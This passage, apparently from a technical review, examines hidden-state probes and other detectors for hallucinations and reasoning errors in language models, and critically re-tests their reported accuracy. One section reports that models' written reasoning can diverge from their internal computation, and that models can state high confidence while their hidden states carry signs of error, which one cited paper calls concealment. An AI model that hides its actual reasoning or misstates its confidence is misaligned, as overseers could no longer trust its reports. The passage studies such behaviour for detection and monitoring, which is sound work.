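| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

The full detector beat the probe by 10 to 21 points on unseen datasets, compared with 3 to 10 on the dataset it had trained on. It therefore helps mostly with transfer to new datasets, where ordinary probes are weakest. The probe was a reasonable baseline because the researchers tried all 32 layers and kept the one that did best on held-out training questions. The gain does not come from a bigger classifier, since making the displacement network four times as wide barely improved it.

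Displacement alone does much worse relative to the probe here than in the original tests. After training on ARC-Challenge, it scored 9 points higher than the probe on unseen datasets in Damirchi and colleagues' tests, but 1 point lower in this comparison. The choice of layer explains little of the difference, because the best layer was close to the middle one used before. The sets of unseen tasks differ, and the two papers may calculate accuracy differently. Displacement also failed to beat the probe on two larger Qwen models, scoring 68.6% against the probe's 68.8% on one and 71.6% against 74.1% on the other. The three-stream detector scored about 82% on both.

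### States or changes

A variant of the detector that scores each stream separately shows which one does the work. All the figures are percentages of right answers after training on ARC-Challenge:

| Test set | Motion | Direction | Region | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4 | 73.2 | 64.7 | 75.1 |
| Story endings | 81.6 | 94.8 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| FACTOR-expert | 40.3 | 69.5 | 41.1 | 57.2 |
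| VitaminC | 60.3 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 65.0 |

On science questions and story endings, the direction stream alone came within two points of the full detector. It uses ordinary hidden states from six depths, much as six small probes would, and no changes between layers. It has under 1% as many parameters as the motion stream. On FACTOR-expert, where each wrong answer alters one fact in a correct text, adding the other streams made the result 12 points worse.

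Motion was the best single stream only on VitaminC, which asks whether a passage supports a claim. On that dataset, it correctly answered 281 questions that both other streams got wrong. Changes between layers may therefore help most in detecting unsupported claims, where the model has to compare two pieces of text. This result comes from one dataset and one training run, so the idea needs more testing.

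The choice of layers mattered more than their number. The detector averaged 75.6% on the reasoning datasets when region and direction used six layers from the middle third of the network, compared with 63.7% for the early third, 69.5% for the late third and 74.0% for all 32 layers. The researchers did not test a middle layer on its own in this experiment, so one might do nearly as well. To test directly whether the changes between layers help, researchers could train a classifier on several layers' states, with and without the differences between them. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes such a control among the independent re-tests covered later.

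### Choosing an answer is not checking an argument

In these results, "reasoning" refers to the type of question. The model under test writes nothing. It reads each question with each of the supplied answers, and the detector picks one. Damirchi and colleagues leave model-written reasoning to future work, and the tests of the three-stream detector don't cover it either.

Choosing the right answer from several is also a different task from detecting a wrong one. The three-stream detector only needs to score the right answer above the wrong ones for the same question, so a question that raises or lowers every score doesn't affect the ranking. A hallucination detector usually has to classify a single answer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* acknowledges that its scores may not work for judging single answers.

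For false facts, a much simpler method often did better than the three-stream detector: picking the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. This method scored 57.9%, 72.3% and 74.6% on three sets of altered facts, while the detector, trained only on the reasoning datasets, averaged 51.9%, 58.2% and 69.5%. On the reasoning datasets, the detector did better, with 73.1% against 55.1% for the simpler method.

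Suppose we gave the detector the equation 2x + 3 = 11 with the candidate answers 3, 4 and 5. It might well learn to choose 4. That would not show whether it could flag the line in a finished solution that wrongly derives x = 3 from 2x = 8.

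## Can errors be detected step by step as a model reasons?

Errors can be detected step by step, at least on problems like those in the training data. The best detectors rank a wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a correct one in about 87% to 93% of pairs. Most of this success comes from training on labelled steps, since a single-layer probe trained on the same labels scores within a few points. Detectors do worse on errors early in a solution, and much worse on new kinds of task. Most of the evidence here concerns reasoning errors, but some of the labels and datasets also cover false or unsupported statements.

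### One mistake, two labels

Suppose a model has to find 5x, given that 2x + 3 = 11, and writes five steps:

1. Subtracting 3 from both sides gives 2x = 8.
2. Dividing by 2 gives x = 3.
3. So 5x = 15.
4. But 2 × 3 + 3 is 9, not 11, so x must be 4.
5. So 5x = 20.

Only step 2 makes a new mistake. Step 3 multiplies correctly but uses the wrong value of x from step 2, and step 4 corrects it. No single label fits step 3, because labeling it correct gives a user who stops reading there a wrong answer without a warning, while labeling it wrong trains a detector to flag a valid multiplication.

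Lu and colleagues therefore give each step two labels. The step label records whether the step introduces an error. The prefix label records whether the reasoning so far, from the first step to this one, still depends on an error. Many benchmarks use a simpler rule, which counts every step after the first error as wrong:

| Step | New error? | Reasoning so far corrupted? | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
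| 1 | no | no | correct |
| 2 | yes | yes | wrong |
| 3 | no | yes | wrong |
| 4 | no | no | wrong |
| 5 | no | no | wrong |

The simpler rule marks the correction and the right answer as wrong. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses this rule on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with the first error marked, but acknowledges that the rule may not fit real reasoning. People also find steps after an error hard to judge. For *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) had about 700 steps labelled by hand. Annotators agreed on 87% of them, and most disagreements were about steps that followed an error. The researchers therefore discarded everything after the first error in each solution.

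A detector that judges each step alone can also flag the wrong step. *ARBOR* (2026) describes a long solution in which step 90 violates an assumption made at step 66. A process reward model, which scores each written step, missed step 90 and flagged step 112, which correctly retracted the mistake.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) turns the two labels into a formula. Each step has a probability α of breaking sound reasoning and a probability β of repairing corrupted reasoning. If g is the probability that the reasoning is sound, then

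g(t) = g(t−1) × (1 − α(t)) + (1 − g(t−1)) × β(t).

In the example, suppose α is 0.9 at step 2 and 0.02 elsewhere, while β is 0.9 at step 4 and 0.05 elsewhere. Starting from g = 1, the probability that the reasoning is corrupted after each of the five steps is 2%, 90%, 86%, 9% and 10%. It stays high at step 3, although that step looks fine by itself, and falls at step 4, when the model corrects the mistake.

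### Detecting errors while the model writes

Lu and colleagues built their detector to run while a model generates text. They collected about 8,200 usable solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning. The solutions contained about 200,000 steps, with each sentence counted as a step. The questions came from existing datasets of multi-step questions and difficult reasoning tasks.

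Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each final answer with the reference answer. It was then told whether the answer was right and assigned both labels to every step. The last prefix label had to be "sound" if the answer was right and "corrupted" if it was wrong. The researchers discarded solutions that broke this rule or whose prefix labels changed in certain implausible ways. Experts checked 5% of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96% of the labels.

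The rule about final answers makes the labels depend on an outcome that isn't known until the reasoning ends. It also means that the last prefix label records only whether the answer was right, not whether the argument was valid.

The detector averages the hidden states of a step's tokens at one layer, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first. A probe turns this average into a step score. A second probe uses the average and the step score to produce a prefix score.

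Training penalises the second probe when its score c(prefix) falls below the step score c(step). The penalty is

max(0, c(step) − c(prefix))² × c(step)².

With a step score of 0.9 and a prefix score of 0.3, the penalty is 0.6² × 0.9² = 0.29. With scores of 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.004. The penalty therefore pushes the prefix score toward high step scores but has little effect when step scores are low. The prefix score can also fall after a correction, although in the published examples it often fell only after several correct steps.

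### What the 87% and 78% count

The paper reports "over 87% accuracy at both levels", but this figure is closer to its AUROC results. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.878 for steps and 0.873 for prefixes, while accuracy was 80% and 79%. Accuracy exceeded 87% at both levels only for the DeepSeek model. Just 14% of that model's steps were wrong, so a detector that never flagged an error would have been about 86% accurate on steps, compared with 93% for the actual detector.

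The paper also says that the detector correctly classifies 78% of solutions "as reasoning unfolds". This matches its accuracy on Llama's solutions using the prefix score at the last step, when the reasoning is complete. About 73% of Llama's answers were wrong, so calling every solution wrong would have been nearly as accurate. The AUROC for this test was 0.73 for Llama, 0.81 for Qwen and 0.92 for the DeepSeek model.

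A streaming detector is most useful early, before the model wastes effort on a bad path. In the first third of Llama's solutions, the step probes caught only about a third of the wrong steps, compared with over 80% in the last third. Errors were rarer early on, which probably made the probes less likely to raise an alarm. But AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last, so late errors were harder to distinguish from correct steps even though the fixed threshold caught more of them.

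The baselines show how much of the performance comes from the labels. All the detectors below learned from the same step labels, and the figures are AUROCs:

| What the detector reads | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, one layer | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| Plain average over all tokens so far | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| Weighted average over the current step | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

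The new detector beats SAPLMA, a single-layer probe designed for factual statements, by 2 to 5 points. For Llama, reading only the last token of each step gave a score of 0.855. On prefixes, the lead over the plain average was at most 1.3 points, averaged over all steps. The lead was larger on Llama's finished solutions, where the scores were 0.727 and 0.611.

Lu and colleagues' detector scores each step separately, without using the previous step's score or hidden state, even though they describe hallucination as a state that evolves. It relies on the current hidden states to carry information about the earlier text. The detector is a pair of single-layer probes applied at every step, so its success is evidence against the criticism that such probes miss reasoning errors.

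The ICR Probe, which tracks changes across layers, did worse than the plain average for all three models when trained on the same prefix labels. This may not be a fair test, because the paper describes the probe as comparing adjacent reasoning steps, which the original method doesn't do.

### Following the path from step to step

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) compare the steps of a solution. They average the last layer's hidden states over each step, which turns the solution into a sequence of points. They hypothesize that correct reasoning follows a fairly regular path and that the first error makes the path jump.

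Their first detector, the "teacher", centres each solution on the average of its correct steps. It then keeps 16 directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps, and measures the motion between the resulting points z(t):

speed = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

acceleration = ‖z(t) − 2z(t−1) + z(t−2)‖.

Suppose four steps lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 3). The speeds between them are 1, 1 and 3, and the acceleration jumps from 0 to 3.2 at the last step, where the path also turns 90 degrees. A small neural network uses such measurements and each point's position to estimate whether the step is wrong.

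The teacher scored an AUROC of 0.91 on ProcessBench, but nobody could use it in practice because it needs to be told which steps are correct. Alvarez and Baheri present it as an upper bound that shows the signal exists. Even that is doubtful, because centring on the correct steps leaks the labels. Suppose the hidden states were pure noise with variance s² in each direction, and a solution had n correct steps. The average squared distance from the centre, per direction, would be

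s² × (1 − 1/n) for a correct step, and s² × (1 + 1/n) for a wrong one,

because each correct step pulls the centre towards itself. With three correct steps, wrong steps would have twice the average squared distance of correct ones, although the states contained no information about errors. The leak would work in any model, so it could also help explain why the teacher's AUROC stayed above 0.90 when the researchers moved it between Qwen, Llama and Mistral.

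The usable version, the "student", is a network that reads the hidden states of all the steps both forwards and backwards. It learns from the step labels and from the teacher's scores. Since it needs the finished solution, it can't raise an alarm while the model is writing. The table compares it with a linear probe that judges each step separately, and with the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is about each token:

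| Dataset | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, student | AUROC, student, dataset left out of training | First error right: entropy / probe / student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 46% / 24% / 34% |
| PRM800K | 0.913 | 0.998 | 0.513 | 44% / 69% / 93% |
| HaluEval | 0.786 | 0.884 | 0.583 | 42% / 69% / 79% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.900 | 0.965 | 0.514 | 69% / 89% / 97% |

ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematics solutions, while the other two datasets mainly test false or unsupported statements. The student's AUROC is 7 to 10 points higher than the probe's on every dataset. The student and the probe both had step labels, so the labels alone don't explain the difference. But the student also had access to later steps, learned from the teacher and used a more flexible network, and the comparison doesn't separate these advantages from the benefit of following the path.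 The labels also follow the simpler rule, under which late steps are wrong more often than early ones, so a network that reads the whole sequence can score higher by learning each step's position.

On ProcessBench, the student was worse than token entropy at identifying the first error. The scoring may favor entropy, because a detector that rarely flags an error is right about most error-free solutions. Even so, the student got the first error right in only 34% of solutions, too few to be much help.

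The student's advantage also disappeared on new data. When one dataset was left out of training, the student's AUROC on that dataset fell to between 0.51 and 0.63. Its scores on models it hadn't trained on were even lower, from 0.33 to 0.59, but these are less informative because different models store information in different positions of the hidden state. The transfer tests didn't include the linear probe, so they don't show whether paths transfer better or worse than single states.

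A slower way to find the failing step is to have the model continue the solution many times from different points, as described earlier. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a search that checked an average of 6.6 points per solution came within two steps of the failing step in 80% of cases. This figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same sampled continuations that had defined which step was the failing one.

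### A measure of change that needs no labels

To find out whether change itself carries a signal, it helps to have a method that learns from no labels at all. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose one called StALT. For each new token, it measures how far the hidden state at each layer has moved since the previous token. It averages these distances over the layers, giving more weight to layers that change the current token's state most:

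StALT = average over tokens of Σ w(t, ℓ) × ‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t−1, ℓ)‖,

where w(t, ℓ) is proportional to exp(‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t, ℓ−1)‖) and the weights for each token add up to 1. Suppose a model had two layers, which changed the current state by 1 and 3. The weights would be 0.12 and 0.88. If the states at those layers had moved by 2 and 5 since the previous token, the token would contribute 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 5 = 4.64.

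In models trained for reasoning, correct solutions tended to have higher StALT scores than incorrect ones. The difference was largest in mathematics and science. It was weak in subjects such as history and law, and in models without reasoning training. Because StALT uses no training labels, these scores are better evidence than the student's results that movement between tokens is related to correct reasoning.

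In many cases, solution length predicted correctness about as well as StALT did, because models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them. In a check on one model and one dataset, StALT still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length, so it isn't only a measure of length. But it gives one score to a whole solution, so it can't identify which step is wrong.

### Reading the computation as a graph

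Zhao and colleagues try to inspect the computation behind each step. Their method has four stages:

1. Replace each feed-forward network in Llama-3.1-8B with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate it using 131,072 features, of which only 128 are active for any token. Researchers can often tell what such a feature responds to, for example multiplication.
2. At the last token of a step, trace backwards from the model's likeliest next tokens to find which features and input tokens influenced them. This produces a graph in which the points are tokens and features and the lines are influences.
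3. Keep the parts that account for most of the influence, such as 80%, and summarise them in numbers. These include how many features are active and how strongly, which layers they belong to, how densely the graph is connected, and the shortest path from an input token to the output.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers, using steps labelled correct or wrong.

The tests used logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and the word problems of GSM8K. A larger Llama model labelled the steps, and for the two artificial tasks the researchers kept only labels that a program confirmed. The table gives AUROCs:

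| Detector | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Best baseline of any kind | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Graph classifier | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

The probe had the same step labels as the graph classifier, so the labels don't explain the gap. But the probe's scores are suspiciously low. In the addition experiments described earlier, single-layer probes were right about 80% to 90% of the time on steps from GSM8K. Here, the linear probe did best on logic and word problems at layer 0, where the model hasn't yet processed the text. This suggests that the probe had learned almost nothing. Only 0.2% of the logic steps, or about 250, were wrong, which is very few for fitting 4,096 weights. The graph classifier uses far fewer numbers, so it may have scored higher partly because it was easier to train.

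The shape of the graph matters less than the individual features in it. Removing the measures of connections and paths lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the measures of individual features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.883. Much of the gain may therefore come from describing the model's state in terms of transcoder features. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* similarly reports that its classifier distinguished two types of failure better with transcoder features than with ordinary hidden states.

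Zhao and colleagues also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked. The AUROC on word problems was still 0.703, so on these problems the classifier may be detecting that a difficult step is coming rather than that the model has made a mistake. On arithmetic, waiting until the model had written the step raised the AUROC from 0.860 to 0.925, so there the graph does seem to reflect the error itself.

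The graph can suggest why a step failed. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model calculated 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrongly multiplied 7 by 14. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched that feature off, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature. These two cases show that the features can affect the outcome, but not that such repairs usually work. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removing a linear probe's error direction from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most four percentage points.

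The graph classifier didn't transfer well between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on word problems, and after training on word problems, it scored 0.551 on arithmetic. Training on all three tasks together brought its scores back up to 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on word problems.

It also raises many more false alarms than true ones because errors are so rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, that means about 11 true alarms and 366 false ones.

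The method requires too much computation for everyday use. The researchers trained a transcoder for every layer on 32 high-end graphics processors, and the method has to build a new graph for each step. They estimate that it needs orders of magnitude more computation than other detectors, and they offer it as a research tool.

### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

A label on a written step describes the text, but it describes the model's computation only if the model used that step to reach its answer, which is not always the case. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, probes could predict the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. The answer was in effect already determined while the models kept writing. On difficult science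 questions, the answer emerged during the reasoning. Reversals in the text occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift, so written corrections like step 4 in the example often reflect a real change inside the model.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' decisions about whether to use an external tool (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026). A linear probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the hidden states to reverse the decision, the model often justified the new choice in its written reasoning.

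A model's hidden states can also contain signs of an error that are missing from its text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that a probe on the first step of a solution predicted whether the answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on correct ones. The paper calls this concealment, but the text classifier only weighted words and couldn't follow an argument, so it may have missed signs that a careful reader would notice.

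A better text classifier can score much closer to a hidden-state probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a classifier using eleven features of complete solutions, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.77 to 0.78, while a probe on hidden states scored 0.81.

When a model's written steps don't match its computation, it is unclear how to label a step. Suppose the model in the five-step example had already computed the answer, 20, before it wrote "x = 3". An annotator would mark step 2 as wrong. A probe might detect no error in the computation that produced the answer, and the benchmark would count that as a miss.

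## How much of the reported accuracy survives stricter tests?

Trained probes still detect many hallucinations under stricter tests, but they don't match their highest reported scores. A probe can score above 0.9 on answers supplied by a dataset and fall to chance on answers the model writes itself. Probes that track changes between layers do almost no better than probes that use ordinary hidden states from the same part of the network. The evidence here covers false answers and statements that a given text doesn't support, not reasoning steps.

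### A text score that rivals the probes

*PARALLAX* (May 2026) is the broadest of these re-tests. Its researchers ran 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, then four of those detectors on eleven more open models with two of the datasets. They suspected that many datasets reveal which answers are wrong. ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers in HaluEval when instructed to (*HaluEval*, 2023), so a probe might learn ChatGPT's wording instead of any sign of an error. The prompts that *PARALLAX* describes for four of the six datasets include both a correct and a hallucinated answer.

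To measure how much the text alone reveals, the researchers used a similarity score that ignores hidden states:

score = cos(tfidf(answer), tfidf(reference answer)).

TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1 and "Sydney" scores 0. This score had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

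The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text score uses the reference answer. If the correct answer under test is the reference itself, it scores 1 and almost any wrong answer scores less, whether or not the dataset has a flaw. The score is a fair control only if the probed model's prompt also contains the reference. That depends on the test setup, since *aiXamine* (2025) describes HaluEval prompts that contain either a factual or a hallucinated answer, not both. A text classifier trained on the answers alone would be a better control.

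A second experiment is more convincing. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, which uses differences between layers, scored 0.96 on the answers supplied with HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. *PARALLAX* attributes the drop to the leaked label, but the errors also changed, from ones ChatGPT invented to the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect. Under either explanation, the probe would work much less well in practice than its 0.96 score suggests.

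The leak also can't explain every result. SAPLMA, the single-layer probe, scored 0.54 on the same supplied answers that gave DRIFT 0.96. The wording may have helped DRIFT much more than SAPLMA, because DRIFT averages hidden states over the whole answer while SAPLMA reads only the last token.

### Who wrote the answers?

The models probed in *PARALLAX* did not write the labelled answers in the two datasets its conclusions rest on, RAGTruth and HaluBench. *PARALLAX* nevertheless calls these datasets "live-generation" and describes the model as responding freely. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 models, none of which is among the twelve in *PARALLAX*. Human annotators then marked anything the source passages contradicted or didn't support, even if it might be true.

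HaluBench also comes with prewritten answers. According to *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025), it combines six older datasets, including RAGTruth and HaluEval. So the supposedly clean dataset contains part of the one that *PARALLAX* treats as contaminated. The text score reached 0.77 on HaluBench, although a diagram in the paper shows it at about 0.50 for live datasets.

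If the twelve models read the stored answers, the tests measure how well one model's hidden states reveal errors in another model's text. If the models instead wrote new answers and the researchers kept the old labels, the labels don't describe the new answers, and a probe would have little to learn from them. Such a mismatch could help explain the poor results on RAGTruth, but it is hard to reconcile with scores above 0.9 on HaluBench.

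The RAGTruth results are also inconsistent. *PARALLAX* states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none significantly beat chance, but its results table gives 0.78 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another. With 100 held-out test answers, guessing would rarely score outside 0.38 to 0.62. So either the 0.78 is a mistake or at least one method clearly beat chance.

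Other figures also conflict. DRIFT scores 0.55 on the medical questions in one table and 0.89 in another. On HaluBench, it scores 0.915 in the main results but 0.804 in the transfer table. Comparisons between detectors on the same data are probably more reliable than the individual scores, because a mistake in preparing the data would affect every detector.

### Changes between layers or ordinary states?

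*PARALLAX* includes the comparison that the studies of layer tracking mostly lacked. DRIFT takes hidden states from four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model, and averages each over the answer's tokens. It then subtracts them in pairs. A control called DRIFT-concat skips the subtraction and places the states of three of those layers side by side. Both use regularised logistic regression. The table gives the average AUROC over twelve models:

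| Detector | What it uses | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | One layer, last token | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT | Differences between four layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat | States of three layers | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions between ten sampled answers | 0.539 | 0.557 |

On TruthfulQA, DRIFT-concat beat DRIFT on all twelve models, and SAPLMA beat it on eleven. On HaluBench, the three probes were practically tied.

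Simple algebra explains why subtraction doesn't help a linear probe. If a probe gives the difference between layers a and b the weights w, its score is

w · (h(b) − h(a)) = w · h(b) − w · h(a).

A probe on the two states can produce the same score as a probe on their difference by using the weights w for one state and −w for the other. It can also use combinations of the states that subtraction discards. Subtraction could make a good probe easier to learn from limited data, but it didn't in this test. Apart from the differences, DRIFT's 49,164 inputs for Llama-3.3-70B include only twelve numbers, a length and an angle for each pair of layers.

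DRIFT scored slightly higher when it read several layers instead of one. For Llama-3.3-70B on HaluBench, it scored 0.915 with four layers and 0.898 with the best single layer. On TruthfulQA, the scores were 0.729 and 0.718.

Lee and colleagues, whose mean-shift analysis appeared earlier, also ran a matched comparison. Every detector received the same stored hidden states from models that had read supplied answers:

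| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| ICR Probe | 0.578 |
| Length ratios and angles between neighbouring layers | 0.798 |
| Differences between neighbouring layers | 0.810 |
| States of three layers, side by side | 0.870 |
| CLAP, a small network that weighs all layers | 0.928 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 0.952 |
| Average of five single-layer linear probes | 0.954 |

The 37-point gap between the ICR Probe and the linear probe may partly reflect how the ICR Probe was tested. Lee and colleagues warn that they used it outside its intended setting. It is designed to track a model while the model generates an answer, but here it was given stored states from finished answers. They don't dispute its much higher published scores. Their own simplified version, in the second row, scored 22 points higher than the ICR Probe, so the result depends heavily on how one adapts the method. They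 also built several of the other detectors to test ideas about geometry, not to compete, and may have tuned them less carefully.

The last two rows are more informative. Averaging five probes from neighbouring layers gained 0.002 over the best single layer. *External Observers May See More Clearly* picked the layers where the average states of factual and hallucinated tokens differed most, but a random set of layers did about as well at finding where hallucinations begin.

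Little of the gain claimed for layer tracking holds up in these results. HSAD's large lead was over methods that used no labelled answers, and the ICR Probe's lead over SAPLMA was small. None of the re-tests includes HSAD or the three-stream detector of August 2026. The three-stream detector's advantage on unseen tasks is therefore still unconfirmed, and most of it seemed to come from ordinary hidden states.

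### From supplied answers to a model's own

Lee and colleagues used supplied answers to isolate the geometry of hidden states, then tested whether that geometry holds when a model generates its own answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, getting 447 right and 370 wrong. The best probe for this model had scored 0.943 on supplied answers, but the direction learned from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the generated ones, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

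The mean shift for generated answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction from supplied answers, with a cosine of −0.095, or an angle of about 95 degrees. A probe trained on a ready-made dataset may therefore fail to detect hallucinations in a model's own output, despite an excellent test score.

This was a small pilot on one model, and the researchers didn't train a new probe on generated answers, so those answers may still contain a signal. Luo and colleagues trained probes on models' own answers, and these averaged about 0.8 for Llama-3-8B. The models and questions differ, but 0.8 is a more realistic expectation for short factual answers than 0.95.

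### A rule that knows only the task

A dataset can also mislead when a model writes its own answers. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that RAGTruth mixes three tasks with very different hallucination rates. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions it wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

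The researchers tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The rule does not use the content of the answer, yet its AUROC was 0.712. Published detectors scored between 0.704 (SAPLMA) and 0.746 (a version of ReDeEP). ReDeEP compares how much an answer draws on the source text with how much it draws on the model's feed-forward networks.

To see how such a rule can do so well, suppose there are 100 outputs for each task. Of the 184 hallucinated outputs, 86 are business descriptions, or 47%. Of the 116 correct ones, only 14 are, or 12%. For a rule that gives only two scores, the AUROC is

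0.5 + (0.47 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.67.

The actual test set has a somewhat different mix, which gives 0.712. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's hidden states recognised the structured-data task perfectly, so a hallucination probe could easily learn the same shortcut.

The shortcut doesn't help within a single task. The other version of ReDeEP scored 0.733 over all three tasks, but 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, where it did worse than guessing. A plain linear probe scored 0.690, 0.638 and 0.656 on the same tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that the more complex methods have no clear advantage over linear probes. They recommend comparing any new detector with a linear probe and with simple rules like this shortcut, and testing it on a dataset it wasn't trained or tuned on.

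### How badly do probes transfer?

Their own tests showed poor transfer between datasets. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, all five detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. *PARALLAX* found similarly poor transfer for DRIFT, which scored above 0.60 in only two of 30 pairings of different datasets. Its best score was 0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench, but HaluBench contains material from HaluEval.

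Adapting a probe with some labelled examples from the new dataset helps, but not enough to restore the original performance. Lee and colleagues used 500 such examples to adapt probes for Mistral-7B and got an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on the new dataset.

Detectors transfer more easily when only the subject of the questions changes. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) trained detectors on three sets of general questions and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. SAPLMA scored between 0.55 and 0.64 across four models, compared with between 0.76 and 0.83 when it was trained on BioASQ itself. The paper's own method scored between 0.72 and 0.78.

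They assume that much of what changes between subjects lies along the direction of the question's hidden state q, so they remove that part from the answer's hidden state a:

v = a − (a · q / ‖q‖²) q.

If a is (3, 4) and q is (2, 0), then a · q is 6 and ‖q‖² is 4. The part of a that lies along q is therefore 6/4 × (2, 0) = (3, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 4). A small neural network then classifies the remaining vectors from several layers.

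Since SAPLMA reads only one layer, the subtraction may not account for the whole improvement. But Yao and colleagues also tested a version that kept the question's hidden state as an extra input, and it did better on familiar datasets and worse on the unseen biomedical questions with all four models. Information about the question therefore seems to help a detector on data like its training data and hurt it on other data. The experiment used one training run, and both the old and the new questions had short answers, so it doesn't contradict the failures to transfer between very different tasks.

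### Can another model's hidden states reveal an error?

Almost every probe described so far is supposed to read the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Two studies from October 2026 instead use a different model, called an observer, which reads the finished text. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave observers the source passages, the question and the answer. They averaged the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a middle layer and trained a linear probe on these averages, using 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth.

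On 2,700 new answers, four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. The shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found explains only a little of this, since the scores within individual tasks were still 0.858 to 0.870 on questions, 0.861 to 0.880 on business descriptions and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries. Answer length also explains little, since comparing only answers of similar length lowered the best score from 0.894 to 0.881.

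These results contradict the claim in *PARALLAX* that RAGTruth is close to impossible for such probes. One likely reason is the amount of training data, since *PARALLAX* trained on 400 answers and Rathmayr and colleagues trained on nearly 40 times as many. But too few examples would not obviously push SAPLMA and DRIFT down to 0.46 and 0.47, so a mismatch between answers and labels remains a possible cause.

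A score near 0.9 may also be close to the highest score that imperfect labels allow. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators checked long answers sentence by sentence. They were right about 77% of the time alone and 89% of the time when two agreed. If a fraction e of the labels in a balanced dataset is wrong at random, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of only 1 − e, so 11% wrong labels would limit it to 0.89. RAGTruth's labels are probably more accurate than that, since Niu and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and a third person reviewed large disagreements.

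Detectors can also use an observer model's states to find where a hallucination begins. *External Observers May See More Clearly* tested this by running Mistral-7B's answers through the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. For the first token of a hallucination, the best detector using SmolLM2's states had a PR-AUC of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best one using Mistral's own states and 0.005 for random guessing. However, the test contained only 57 such tokens and used one training run, and two simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's states, so the two models are best treated as roughly equal here.

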